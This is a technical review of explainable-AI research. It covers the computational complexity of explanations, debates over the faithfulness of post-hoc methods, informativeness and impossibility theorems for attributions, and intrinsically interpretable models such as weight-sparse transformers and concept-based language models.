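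The same distinction affects the models that credit-scoring companies choose for their interpretability. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that Shapley values are easy to compute for linear regression but #P-hard for logistic regression, which only adds the conversion of the weighted sum into a probability. The obvious remedy is to explain the weighted sum instead. The fast algorithm for product kernels similarly explains a kernel machine's score, not the class derived from it.

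The value function can matter more than the model. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing observational Shapley values from a dataset is #P-hard even for a transparent model that just returns one of its features. The difficulty comes from correlations in the data, which the algorithm has to account for with every set of known features. No improvement to path-dependent TreeSHAP could therefore make it return exact observational values in polynomial time, unless standard complexity assumptions are false.

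### What makes a particular model hard

The models people use are often special cases of broad families such as forests and networks. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, therefore ask which properties of a model make it hard to explain. They use parameterised complexity, which treats some quantity k, such as the number of trees, separately from the size n of the whole problem.

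In the best case, the problem is fixed-parameter tractable, which means that k affects the running time but not the power to which n is raised, as in 2ᵏ · n. In a worse case, the time grows like nᵏ. With k = 10 and n = 1,000, 2ᵏ · n is about a million steps and nᵏ is 10³⁰. In the worst case, the problem stays NP-hard even for some fixed value of k.

How hard it is to explain a tree ensemble depends on the number and size of its trees. If both are small, finding even the smallest sufficient reason is fixed-parameter tractable. If only the number of trees is small, an algorithm can still find a sufficient reason with no superfluous features, but the exponent in its running time grows with the number of trees, and a fixed-parameter tractable algorithm probably does not exist. If only the size of the trees is small, even finding a sufficient reason with no superfluous features is hard.

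A rule set approves an application if any one of its rules applies. Finding a sufficient reason with no superfluous features is hard for a single rule set, even if every rule is short, but easy for a single tree. This is surprising, because many people would find a list of rules easier to read than a tree. The task is hard because rules can overlap or complement each other. If one rule approves homeowners with savings and another approves homeowners without savings, then owning a home is enough, but a reader can only see this by combining the rules. In a long list, the relevant combination may involve dozens of rules.

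The model's family hardly matters when an explanation changes only a few features. Ordyniak and colleagues point out that an algorithm can try every change of up to k features and run the model each time. With 100 yes/no features and at most three changes, that takes 166,750 runs, which is little work for a computer whether the model is a forest, a kernel machine or a modest network. This favours counterfactual explanations, such as those banks might give to rejected applicants, because a single example is enough to show that a change would reverse a decision. Showing that a reason is sufficient is harder because it requires ruling out every exception.

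Ordyniak and colleagues conclude that models are not simply interpretable or uninterpretable, since each kind supports different explanations at different costs.

### Does computational hardness matter to people?

One objection is that these complexity results don't measure human understanding. A computer can almost instantly find the smallest input change that would alter the prediction of a linear model with 10,000 features, but a person would need over a day to work through one of the model's predictions. The smallest sufficient reason for a prediction might contain 3,000 features, and nobody would learn much from it. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete for trees, but anyone can do it at a glance when the tree has only two splits.

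Hardness results also describe the worst case as models grow, so they are weak evidence of how hard any one model is to explain. An ordinary model with 20 yes/no features has only about a million possible inputs, so a computer can answer all five queries by trying every one. Even for larger models, the hard cases in the proofs may be rare in practice. Bassan and colleagues cite several projects that translate questions about tree ensembles into logical formulas for general-purpose solvers, which can be fast even on problems that are hard in the worst case.

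Barceló and colleagues accept much of this. They do not present their measure of interpretability as definitive, and they note that its results depend on the choice of queries. They also suggest looking for parameters that better reflect how hard models are to interpret in practice, as the later work on the number and size of trees does.

The best reply to the objection is that people depend on computed explanations precisely when a model is too large to read. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that two facts about her were enough for the rejection, whatever else she had written. If the bank uses a large forest, checking that claim is coNP-complete, so no known method is both always correct and always fast. The bank can run a solver that may not finish in time, accept an estimate that may be wrong, or use a model for which the check is easy. It faces the same options however intelligent the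 applicant is and however clearly it words its letter.

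## Can an explanation of a complicated model be faithful and informative?

An explanation that a computer can find quickly may still be inaccurate, or accurate but too uninformative to be useful. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explanations of black boxes must be false somewhere. Later theorems suggest that many explanations without this fault provide very little information about the model.

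### Rudin's argument

Rudin, a computer scientist, takes an explanation to be a second, separate model that is supposed to reproduce most of a black box's behaviour. The argument then has four steps:

- An explanation that reproduced everything the black box computes would equal the black box.
- People could then use the explanation and discard the black box.
- So if people still need the black box, the explanation must be wrong for some inputs.
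- Nobody knows for certain which inputs those are, so people can't trust the explanation, and therefore can't trust the black box either.

A small error rate can matter a lot. A tree that tests only x₁ agrees with the two-condition function on nine of the ten data points. The tree wrongly predicts approval for the tenth, an applicant with a steady income and a bad credit record. The bank rejects her, so she is likely to ask for an explanation.

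Rudin adds that if a fully faithful and readable explanation exists, the original model was already interpretable. By that standard, a forest of 500 trees is interpretable whenever a two-split tree computes the same function, so interpretability would be a property of the function. But Rudin also describes interpretable models as constrained in their form, which makes interpretability a property of the representation.

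A second complaint is that some explanations match a model's predictions but use different features. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race mattered in their model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. She would call such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

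Rudin advises using an interpretable model from the start. Her advice depends on the claim that simple models usually predict about as well as complicated ones when the data consist of meaningful features. Her main example is a three-rule model that uses age and past crimes to predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS.

### True but incomplete explanations

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that an explanation is a second model, because an explanation can be accurate without being complete. A bank could tell the applicant at (1,0) that a clean credit record would have reversed the decision, or that her bad record was enough for a rejection whatever her income. Both statements are exactly true of the two-condition function, but neither could replace it, because neither determines its output for every applicant.

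An explanation can also answer one question and ignore the rest. With a narrow kernel, LIME's explanation of (1,1) approaches x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is wrong only at (0,0). That error doesn't matter to someone who wants to know what happens when one condition changes. But people who receive a local explanation seldom learn which inputs it holds for.

Rudin anticipates part of this reply and objects that an explanation can omit so much that it makes no sense. In one of her examples, a saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that count as evidence for the label "Siberian husky". The map for "transverse flute" looks essentially the same. Both maps may be right about which pixels matter, but a reader still can't tell why the network scores one label higher than the other.

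*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme case of an explanation that merely repeats the prediction, such as "the model rejected you because its output was 'reject'". This explanation is perfectly faithful but useless. A defence of post-hoc explanation therefore has to show that people learn something from the explanation, as well as that it is true.

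### Explanations as idealised models

Some philosophers defend even explanations that are partly false. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) responds to critics who think post-hoc methods produce rationalisations and only "ersatz understanding". He reconstructs their argument from three premises: the explanation computes a different function from the black box, it sometimes makes different predictions, and anything with both faults probably provides no significant understanding. He accepts the first two and rejects the third.

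His counterexamples come from science. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that gas molecules do not interact. Physicists have a more accurate equation, but they still learn from the simpler law and know roughly when it works. Biologists who study why vampire bats share food use models with infinite populations and asexual reproduction. These assumptions are far from true, but they isolate the long-run benefit of returning favours.

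Fleisher finds the same three benefits in LIME. Its linear model is simple enough to understand, a zero weight shows that a feature makes no important difference, and restricting attention to small changes picks out patterns people can act on. In one well-known case, LIME revealed that a classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and the developers didn't need an exact copy of the classifier to see the problem.

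Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, makes a similar case for scientific research. Oh uses the term "bounded factivity" for truth within limits that the researcher states. He also points out that an interpretable model is an approximation of the world. He argues that if people can learn about the world from an imperfect model, they can also learn about a model from an imperfect explanation.

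Oh's main example is a study by Klein and colleagues of pancreatic tissue in type 2 diabetes. Explanation methods indicated that their best model relied more on alpha cells, delta cells and nerve structures than on beta cells, the usual focus of diabetes research. The explanations also led the researchers to measure the distance between clusters of hormone-producing cells and fat cells, which was significantly shorter in patients with diabetes after adjustment for age, sex and body mass index.

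This is a good defence of explanations as a source of hypotheses, but it doesn't show that the explanations were faithful. The evidence for the shorter distance comes from the tissue measurements, and would be just as strong if the idea had come from a misleading saliency map. A rejected loan applicant has no such independent check, because the explanation itself is supposed to be her evidence.

The comparison with physics has a similar gap, because physicists have tested the ideal gas law under many conditions and know where it fails, whereas LIME's users often don't know where its explanations fail. Fleisher concedes that well-supported explanations may be rare at present, and claims only that nothing rules them out in principle. Explanation methods do have one advantage over physics, since a developer can easily run a model on any input. People can also examine the inside of an AI system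 more easily than an expert's intuition, as Oh notes. But these advantages help developers and auditors with access to the model more than they help applicants.

Medicine falls between these cases, because a doctor can check an explanation against other evidence but also has to make a decision. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Christian Bjerring, 2026) argues that even approximate explanations can make doctors who work with AI more accurate and help them justify their decisions. Experiments are needed to find out whether they have these effects, since neither Rudin's argument nor the analogy with science can settle it.

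### Measuring what an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues give a mathematical definition of a useful explanation, which they call informative. Suppose we know only that a model belongs to some set of functions F, such as all decision trees of depth three. Its prediction for one input rules out every function in F that gives a different output for that input. An explanation may rule out more, and it is informative if it makes the set of remaining functions less complex, as measured by Rademacher complexity.

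To calculate this quantity, draw n inputs at random and toss a coin to give each a label of +1 or −1. Then find the function in the set that best fits the labels, multiply its output on each input by that input's label, and average the products. Averaging again over many draws gives

Rₙ(F) = average of max over f in F of [σ₁f(x₁) + … + σₙf(xₙ)] / n,

where the σ's are the random labels. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set that can fit any labels has complexity 1. A set with a single function has complexity 0, because a fixed function matches coin tosses only by chance. High complexity means that the model could still do almost anything.

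We can do a small calculation of our own with the two-condition function. Two yes/no inputs have four combinations, so there are 16 possible yes/no functions. For simplicity, we use each combination once instead of drawing inputs at random, and count "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1.

| What we know | Functions left | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 1 |
| The output at (1,1) is "yes" | 8 | 0.75 |
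| Also, changing x₂ alone would reverse it | 4 | 0.5 |
| Also, changing x₁ alone would reverse it | 2 | 0.25 |

Shapley values do even better here. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, both inputs have an interventional value of 0.3 at (1,1). The values add up to 0.6, so the average output over the ten data points must be 0.4. The four points at (1,1) account for all of that, so every other output must be "no". That leaves only one function, and the complexity is 0.

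We could rule out the linear model 0.6x₁ + 0.6x₂ − 0.2, which has the same Shapley values and output at (1,1), only because we knew in advance that every output was "yes" or "no". How much a reader can learn from an explanation therefore depends on what they already know.

### Why one gradient reveals so little

Suppose we know only that a model is differentiable, with outputs between −1 and 1, and we then learn its gradient at a point x₀. This rules out every function with a different gradient there, but the remaining functions have the same Rademacher complexity as the original set. The reason is easiest to see with a single input.

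Adding the function 0.001 · sin(1000(x − x₀)) to a model changes no output by more than 0.001, but it raises the slope at x₀ by 1. A model's slope at one point can therefore be almost anything while its outputs stay nearly the same.

Given any random inputs and labels, the proof starts with a function that fits them well and changes it only near x₀. With probability 1, none of the random inputs is exactly x₀, so some small region around x₀ contains none of them. Inside that region, we can bend the function until it has the reported gradient at x₀, while keeping its output at x₀ the same. Its outputs at the random inputs don't change, so the functions with the reported gradient fit random labels as well as the whole set does.

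Fixing this also requires a limit on how fast the gradient can change, because if only the function's steepness is limited, a small enough bend can still produce the reported gradient. If a slope is 2 at x₀ and can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, it is still at least 1.5 half a unit away. If it can change by 100 per unit, we can't be sure that it is positive beyond a distance of 0.02. Günther and colleagues prove that any finite limit of this kind, combined with a limit on steepness, makes a gradient informative, but if the limit is weak, the gradient may be useless in practice.

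### Which explanations are informative

Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other kinds of explanation. An anchor consists of a rule, such as "income above 30,000 and debts below 5,000", and the share of inputs covered by the rule that get the same decision as the input being explained. The table gives the main results, where "deep trees" means the set of all trees, with no limit on depth, and "shallow trees" those with a fixed limit.

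| Explanation | Not informative about | Informative about |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions, all polynomials, linear functions with small wiggles | Linear functions, functions with limited steepness and curvature |
| Interventional Shapley values | Deep trees, additive models built from deep trees | Shallow trees, functions that are constant on the cells of a known grid |
| Anchor with exceptions | Deep trees | Shallow trees |
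| Anchor without exceptions | | Deep trees |
| Some input with a different decision | Deep trees, all continuous functions | Shallow trees, functions of limited steepness if the score at that input is also given |
| Nearest input with a different decision | | Deep trees, all continuous functions |

Even for an additive model, an explanation can be faithful but uninformative. Shapley values recover exactly what each feature contributes to a prediction, compared with its average contribution. But if each feature's curve can jump up and down without limit, knowing the contribution of an income of 31,200 reveals nothing about the contribution of an income of 31,300. The explanation is easy to read, but a person can't use it to predict how the model treats anyone else.

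Anchors without exceptions and nearest counterfactuals avoid the problem because they describe a whole region. An applicant who learns that the nearest approved input is at distance 5 also learns that the model rejects every input closer to hers. These explanations correspond to two of the hard queries from complexity theory, sufficient reasons and smallest changes. In practice, counterfactual software usually searches for a nearby input with a different decision, without guaranteeing that it is the nearest.

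Ease of computation and informativeness are therefore different things. Shapley values for a single tree take only polynomial time to compute, but they are uninformative about deep trees. Complexity theory measures how long it takes to obtain an answer, while Günther and colleagues measure how far the answer narrows down the function. (The complexity results mostly concern yes/no inputs, and these results mostly concern continuous ones.)

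Adding a guarantee can also make an explanation informative. A gradient becomes informative about functions of limited steepness if the developer also certifies that the gradient changes slowly within a stated distance of the input. Developers could also disclose that the whole model is smooth, and they can train for smoothness. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that, without some such assurance, current local methods are suitable for audits or for the EU's AI Act, which gives some people a right to an explanation.

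### Predicting what happens when a feature changes

People often read an attribution as a guide to what would happen if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* proves that this reading can be no better than guessing (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*).

The theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average reference output. Linearity requires that, when a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

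The theorem also requires that the feature can vary continuously around the input, and that some of the reference data lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Finally, the set of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this last condition, but linear models don't.

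Suppose a model has one feature, the input is x = 1, and the only reference point is x = 0. The first model is f(x) = x. The second also starts at 0, but has slope 2 until x = 0.75 and slope −2 after that. Both models give 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so any complete method must give the feature an attribution of 1 in both. But raising x slightly above 1 increases the first model's output and reduces the second's.

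Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any two local behaviours a user might want to tell apart. If she uses only the attribution to decide whether a model's output rises or falls with a feature, her lowest success rate on models where it rises and her lowest on models where it falls can't add up to more than 100%, which she could also achieve by tossing a coin.

This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more informative for trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used each feature's attribution to predict whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it would, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much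 better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect the difference arose because the tabular networks had learned simpler functions.

These results are strong evidence against a common use of Shapley values, but they don't show that the values are wrong. A Shapley value compares a prediction with an average, so it doesn't measure what a small change would do. As an example of this confusion, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the estimated survival benefit.

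Making a change and running the model is a more reliable way to find out what the change does. Suppose a developer wants to know whether varying one feature by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%, in a model whose output can't change faster than the feature. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, five runs at random values of the feature detect such sensitivity over 90% of the time and never give a false alarm. Ten features that vary together require about 20,000 runs. The method needs a limit on how fast the output can change, but SHAP would still be unreliable for this question under the same limit.

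### What the theorems leave open

An explanation can be "not informative" in this narrow sense and still be useful by most standards. An anchor that holds for 95% of the inputs it covers is uninformative about deep trees because the calculation draws random labels first and then picks a function whose exceptions fall where they are needed to match those labels. A bank's model, however, is already fixed when the next applicant arrives. If she is a random draw from the people the anchor covers, someone who knows the anchor can predict the model's decision about her with 95% accuracy.

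The same applies to global surrogates, although the theorems don't cover them directly. By our reading, a surrogate that agrees with a deep tree on 95% of inputs would also fail the test, because tiny exceptions can fit into the other 5%. It could still be a good guide to how the model treats most people, but not for someone who needs to know whether she is one of the exceptions, which was Rudin's worry. An exact surrogate, such as a single tree that reproduces a forest, leaves only one possible function, but it may be too large to read.

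An applicant might reasonably want less than Günther and colleagues require. If a bank truthfully tells her that it would have approved her with an income of 34,000, she has something to aim for. But she will probably assume that 35,000 would also be enough, and a deep tree might reject her at that income. Her inference is safe only if the bank can confirm that a higher income never counts against an applicant.

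Collecting more explanations doesn't necessarily help. Günther and colleagues state that if each of several explanations is uninformative, all of them together are too. This is true of gradients, for example, because a function can have a separate small bend at every point where someone asks for an explanation. If each explanation is informative, many of them together might reveal whether a model discriminates, but we don't yet know how many that would take.

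Knowing more about a model can in principle make an explanation more informative, but the yes/no definition of "informative" makes this hard to judge. A forest of 500 trees of depth ten can be written as one tree of depth at most 5,000, so it belongs to a set of depth-limited trees about which Shapley values count as informative under this definition. But the proof for that set uses at least 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ random inputs, more than there are atoms in the universe. Günther and colleagues recognise that the next step is to measure how much information an explanation provides.

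*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a related theorem, that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable under retraining and complete at once. A tree that tests only x₁ and a tree that tests only x₂ are each right on nine of the ten data points. A faithful ranking puts x₁ first for the first tree and x₂ first for the second, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both, and a complete one can't contain ties. An analyst who wants to learn about the data may prefer to report the tie, but an auditor of one particular tree needs the faithful ranking.

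### How researchers check explanations

People who use explanation methods have no standard way of checking whether the results are true of the model, and some don't check at all. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that used an explanation method. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| How they checked the explanations | Share |
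|---|---|
| Compared them with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| Ran sanity checks | 38.2% |
| Used quantitative measures | 35.3% |
| Did not check faithfulness, or assumed it | 23.5% |
| Ran studies with users | 11.8% |

The most common check, comparing an explanation with expert opinion, is a poor test of faithfulness. If the two disagree, either the explanation is wrong about the model or the model is wrong about the world, and the comparison can't show which. A false explanation of a bad model can also pass, since a method that always returned plausible features would agree with the experts.

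Respondents chose methods mainly because they were easy to use (52.9%) or popular (47.1%), while 29.4% mentioned rigorous research. Not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was one of the two most common difficulties (44.1%). Even so, about three quarters said the methods had helped them significantly or moderately. The sample is small, and people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part.

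Moshkovitz and colleagues also used a language model to review 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to the model's answers, 77% of the papers proposed new methods, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. The model classified 56% as claiming to test faithfulness and 11% as including a user study. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them.

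The paper, which Rudin co-wrote, still recommends interpretable models where they are feasible. But it accepts that nobody knows how to build interpretable versions of many modern systems, including large language models, and that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available for them. In *Justifiability and AI*, Savulescu, Babic and Cohen ask what people should do if post-hoc methods don't work and interpretable models can't be scaled up. Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to start by stating whom an explanation is for and what that person should be able to do with it. They regard faithfulness as usually necessary but not sufficient, because a correct explanation can still be too coarse to help.

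## Can training make a model easier to explain?

If interpretability depends on the model, then training the model differently should improve its explanations, even with the same explanation procedure. There is some theoretical reason to expect this, since a gradient is more informative about a function whose slope changes slowly, and training can encourage such functions.

### Robust networks and explanation penalties

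In one early case, image classifiers became easier to explain as a side effect of adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to resist small pixel changes chosen to fool it. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues compared the gradients of ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The gradients of the ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of the adversarially trained networks followed the edges and outlines of objects.

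One possible explanation comes from linear models. An adversary who can change every input by up to ε can lower the score w·x by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). If a pixel helps only slightly, the adversary can use its weight to lower the score by more than the pixel raises it. Adversarial training therefore shrinks that weight, and the gradient concentrates on the pixels most closely related to the class. However, in earlier experiments by Madry and colleagues (2018), adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 95.2% to 87.3%.

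The clearer gradient pictures were no more faithful than the noisy ones, because a gradient is exact for any differentiable network. The noise accurately reflected how ordinary networks respond to patterns people can't see. Training made the pictures clearer by changing which patterns the network responded to.

Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues aimed at faithfulness directly in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2020). They trained networks to minimise

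prediction loss + γ · average of [f(x′) − g(x′)]²,

where the points x′ lie near a training input and g is the linear model that best imitates f there. Local explanations of these networks were more faithful and more stable than those of ordinary networks.

To calculate the effect of such a penalty on the two-condition data, suppose the model can give any score to each of the four inputs and the penalty weights the inputs equally.

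| Penalty | Score at (1,1) | Score at (1,0) and (0,1) | Score at (0,0) | Squared error on the ten points | Squared error of the linear explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| γ = 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.2 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0156 |
| Extremely strong | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.04 | 0 |

In the last row, the model has become 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.1. LIME returns coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5 for this model at every input and kernel width, whereas its coefficients for the original function varied with the input and the kernel width. With a cutoff of 0.5, the bank's decisions haven't changed. But a bank that used the score itself, for example to set interest rates, would treat people who meet one condition differently from people who meet neither, although the correct score for both groups is 0.

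### Weight-sparse transformers

A newer approach limits the connections between a network's units. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, and their sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. Each unit then connects to only a few others, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many units.

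To measure the benefit, they wrote 20 tasks in which a model must choose between two continuations of some code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a pruning algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every unit outside it was fixed at its average value. The algorithm found circuits about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense one with similar overall loss.

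Some of these circuits are small enough to describe in full. The one for quotation marks has nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that record to where the string has to close.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause errors. Long lists did cause errors in both the pruned circuit and the complete model, as well as in dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting how a model behaves on new inputs is much better evidence of understanding than a neat diagram of the circuit.

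Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce frontier models. Leo Gao writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that the method "comes at a terrible cost". He calls the need to train a special model a downside, but accepts it because the circuits are so clean.

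The work after training is also considerable. People still have to choose a task, run the pruning algorithm and interpret what is left. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. They also tried to explain an existing dense model by training a sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal values. When they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark opened a string and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. They describe these results as preliminary.

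### Are the small circuits real?

The pruning step was a weak point. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on children's stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. He then gave the pruning algorithm a nonsense task, which was to continue a sentence with "is" if it mentions a boy and with "when" if it mentions a girl. The algorithm found a circuit of about 30 units that was right over 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed about ten units.

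Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori pruned the model only on sentences that named one boy and one girl. A circuit can predict the pronoun in these sentences by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The original model must have matched the first name, since it was also right on 81% of sentences where both names had the same gender. Many of the pruned circuits got nearly all of those wrong.

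Drori blames the pruning algorithm and draws no conclusion about sparse training. His version also set the removed units to zero instead of to their averages, which he suspects made the problem worse. Even so, the 16-fold difference is stronger evidence that sparse models contain small sets of units that can do these tasks than that the models normally use only those units to do them. The bracket experiment is more convincing because it tested the complete model.

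A later comparison avoids pruning altogether. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, ran one automated procedure on two sparse and two dense models. It sets a single weight to zero, finds the words where the model's predictions change most, and asks a language model to write short rules for when the weight matters. To test a rule, the procedure restores the weight only where the rule applies and calculates

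recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss).

For example, if removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010, and restoring it where the rule applies leaves the loss 0.002 above normal, recovery is 80%. A rule passes if its recovery is at least 75%, restoring the weight everywhere else recovers at most 25%, and the rule applies to no more than half of the text. The second requirement excludes rules that miss many of the places where the weight matters.

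| Model | Weights that pass on the text used to write the rule | Weights that pass reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense counterpart of Drori's model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense general model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models are the cleanest comparison because they share an architecture and training data. On new text, the share of nonzero weights that are interpretable is more than six times as high in the sparse model as in the dense one. On the original text it is less than twice as high, so testing only on that text would have missed most of the difference.

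This is good evidence that a change in training can make the same procedure work better. But about 85% of the nonzero weights in even the best model have no reliable short rule, and a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it does. Testing one weight at a time also favours sparse models, because a dense network may represent a concept clearly as a pattern across many weights, none of which means anything alone.

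### A language model built from named concepts

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger attempt. Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs, has eight billion parameters and a vocabulary of 33,732 named concepts, such as academic publishing. An automated system extracted the concepts from millions of documents and labelled the training text with them.

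Just before the model chooses a word, a "concept module" divides its internal vector h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε.

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for the named concepts, u is a similar sum for 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model learns by itself, and ε is the remainder. The final step is linear, so the score of each possible next word is exactly the sum of the contributions from each concept and the remainder.

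The exactness guarantees less than it seems to, because the remainder ε is defined as whatever is left over. If h is 10, k is 6 and u is 3, then ε is 1. If the module had set k to 2 instead, ε would be 5 and the model would choose the same word. Anyone could divide an ordinary network's vector this way after training, so the training itself has to make the division meaningful. Steerling-8B therefore learns to predict the concept labels, keep the named and unnamed parts separate, and work when parts of the remainder are randomly missing.

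After Steerling-8B's main training, concepts accounted for 87.6% of the size of the contributions to its predictions. That figure includes unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction a person can understand. A language model rated how well the words that each named concept promotes fit its name, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. Both measures improved with larger models trained on more data. But they can't show that Steerling-8B is more interpretable than an ordinary model, because an ordinary model has no concept module to measure.

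The Guide Labs team did make a controlled comparison of capability, training two kinds of language model with and without the module over a thousandfold range of computing power. They report that the module caused a small, fixed shift in how performance scales. The smallest models complicate the comparison because the module made up about 89% of their parameters, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B.

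Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six older open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, ranged from 48.2% to 67.3%. The models also differ in training data, so the gap doesn't measure how much interpretability lowers the score.

In a smaller experiment, the team measured part of that loss in performance more directly by training a model of about 1.5 billion parameters without the remainder, so that concepts had to account for everything. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% with the remainder, so the team kept the remainder. This suggests that the module reduces performance so little partly because the model doesn't have to rely on it completely.

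Two of Steerling-8B's three kinds of explanation still come from separate procedures. The system finds similar training texts by translating the model's internal vectors into another model's representation and searching for close matches. This does not test whether those texts caused the output. The team scores the words of a prompt using integrated gradients, with a "mask" symbol as the baseline.

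The mask is a better baseline than the usual ones because Steerling-8B learned to fill in masked words, so it was trained on inputs with missing information. The team also says that the model was trained on the states along the path from the mask to the word. As with yes/no inputs, that seems true only of the two ends, since in training a word is either masked or visible.

### Concepts that carry extra information

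*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey by Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), distinguishes the two approaches by calling a method intrinsic if its interpretable parts lie on the computation path, so that changing them directly changes the output. A concept bottleneck model meets this criterion because it predicts concepts from the input and then predicts the output from those concepts alone, whereas a sparse autoencoder trained to describe a finished network does not.

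Passing is not enough, because of a problem known as concept leakage. Suppose a bank's model has a single concept, "steady income", with these scores:

| Steady income? | Clean record? | "Steady income" score | Decision if the cutoff is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 | Approve |
| Yes | No | 0.8 | Reject |
| No | Yes | 0.2 | Reject |
| No | No | 0 | Reject |

The income score, rounded to the nearest whole number, is correct for every applicant. The decision depends only on this score, and raising it above 0.9 would turn a rejection into an approval. But the score's decimals also carry information about the credit record, so the model still computes the two-condition function. Telling an applicant that her income score was slightly too low correctly describes how the model rejected her, but it misleads her about what the score means, and she will try to raise her income when the problem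 is her credit record.

A fixed list of concepts leaves out useful information, so many concept models also have a deliberate side channel that lets some of it bypass the list, such as the unnamed concepts and remainder in Steerling-8B. The survey still classifies these hybrids as intrinsic, and says they give up some fidelity for capability. That label is reasonable for the design, but it doesn't show how much of a particular prediction came through the side channel.

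Designers can reduce leakage by training the output stage on the true concept labels, which have no extra decimal places to carry other information. The Guide Labs team did this for part of the training, but by the end the model had to rely on its own predictions, as it does in practice. Their measure of overlap between the named and unnamed parts was 1.55 after the main training and rose to 2.86 when they trained the model to follow instructions.

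When the team first added concepts' directions to the model's internal vectors, roughly a third of the concepts they tried never became active, no matter how large the addition. They had to train the model to respond. Building a concept into the architecture therefore doesn't guarantee that people can use it to control the model.

### Many equally accurate models

Whether a model must lose accuracy to be interpretable depends partly on how many good models there are. The Rashomon set contains every model in a family with an error within a tolerance θ of the best model's. Breiman's 32 distinct networks with about the same test error are an example.

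For the two-condition data, only one of the 16 possible yes/no functions makes no errors, and a tree needs two splits to compute it. If we tolerate one error in ten, the Rashomon set grows to three functions. The two new ones, "x₁ alone" and "x₂ alone", need just one split each, so we can use a simpler model only if we accept that error rate.

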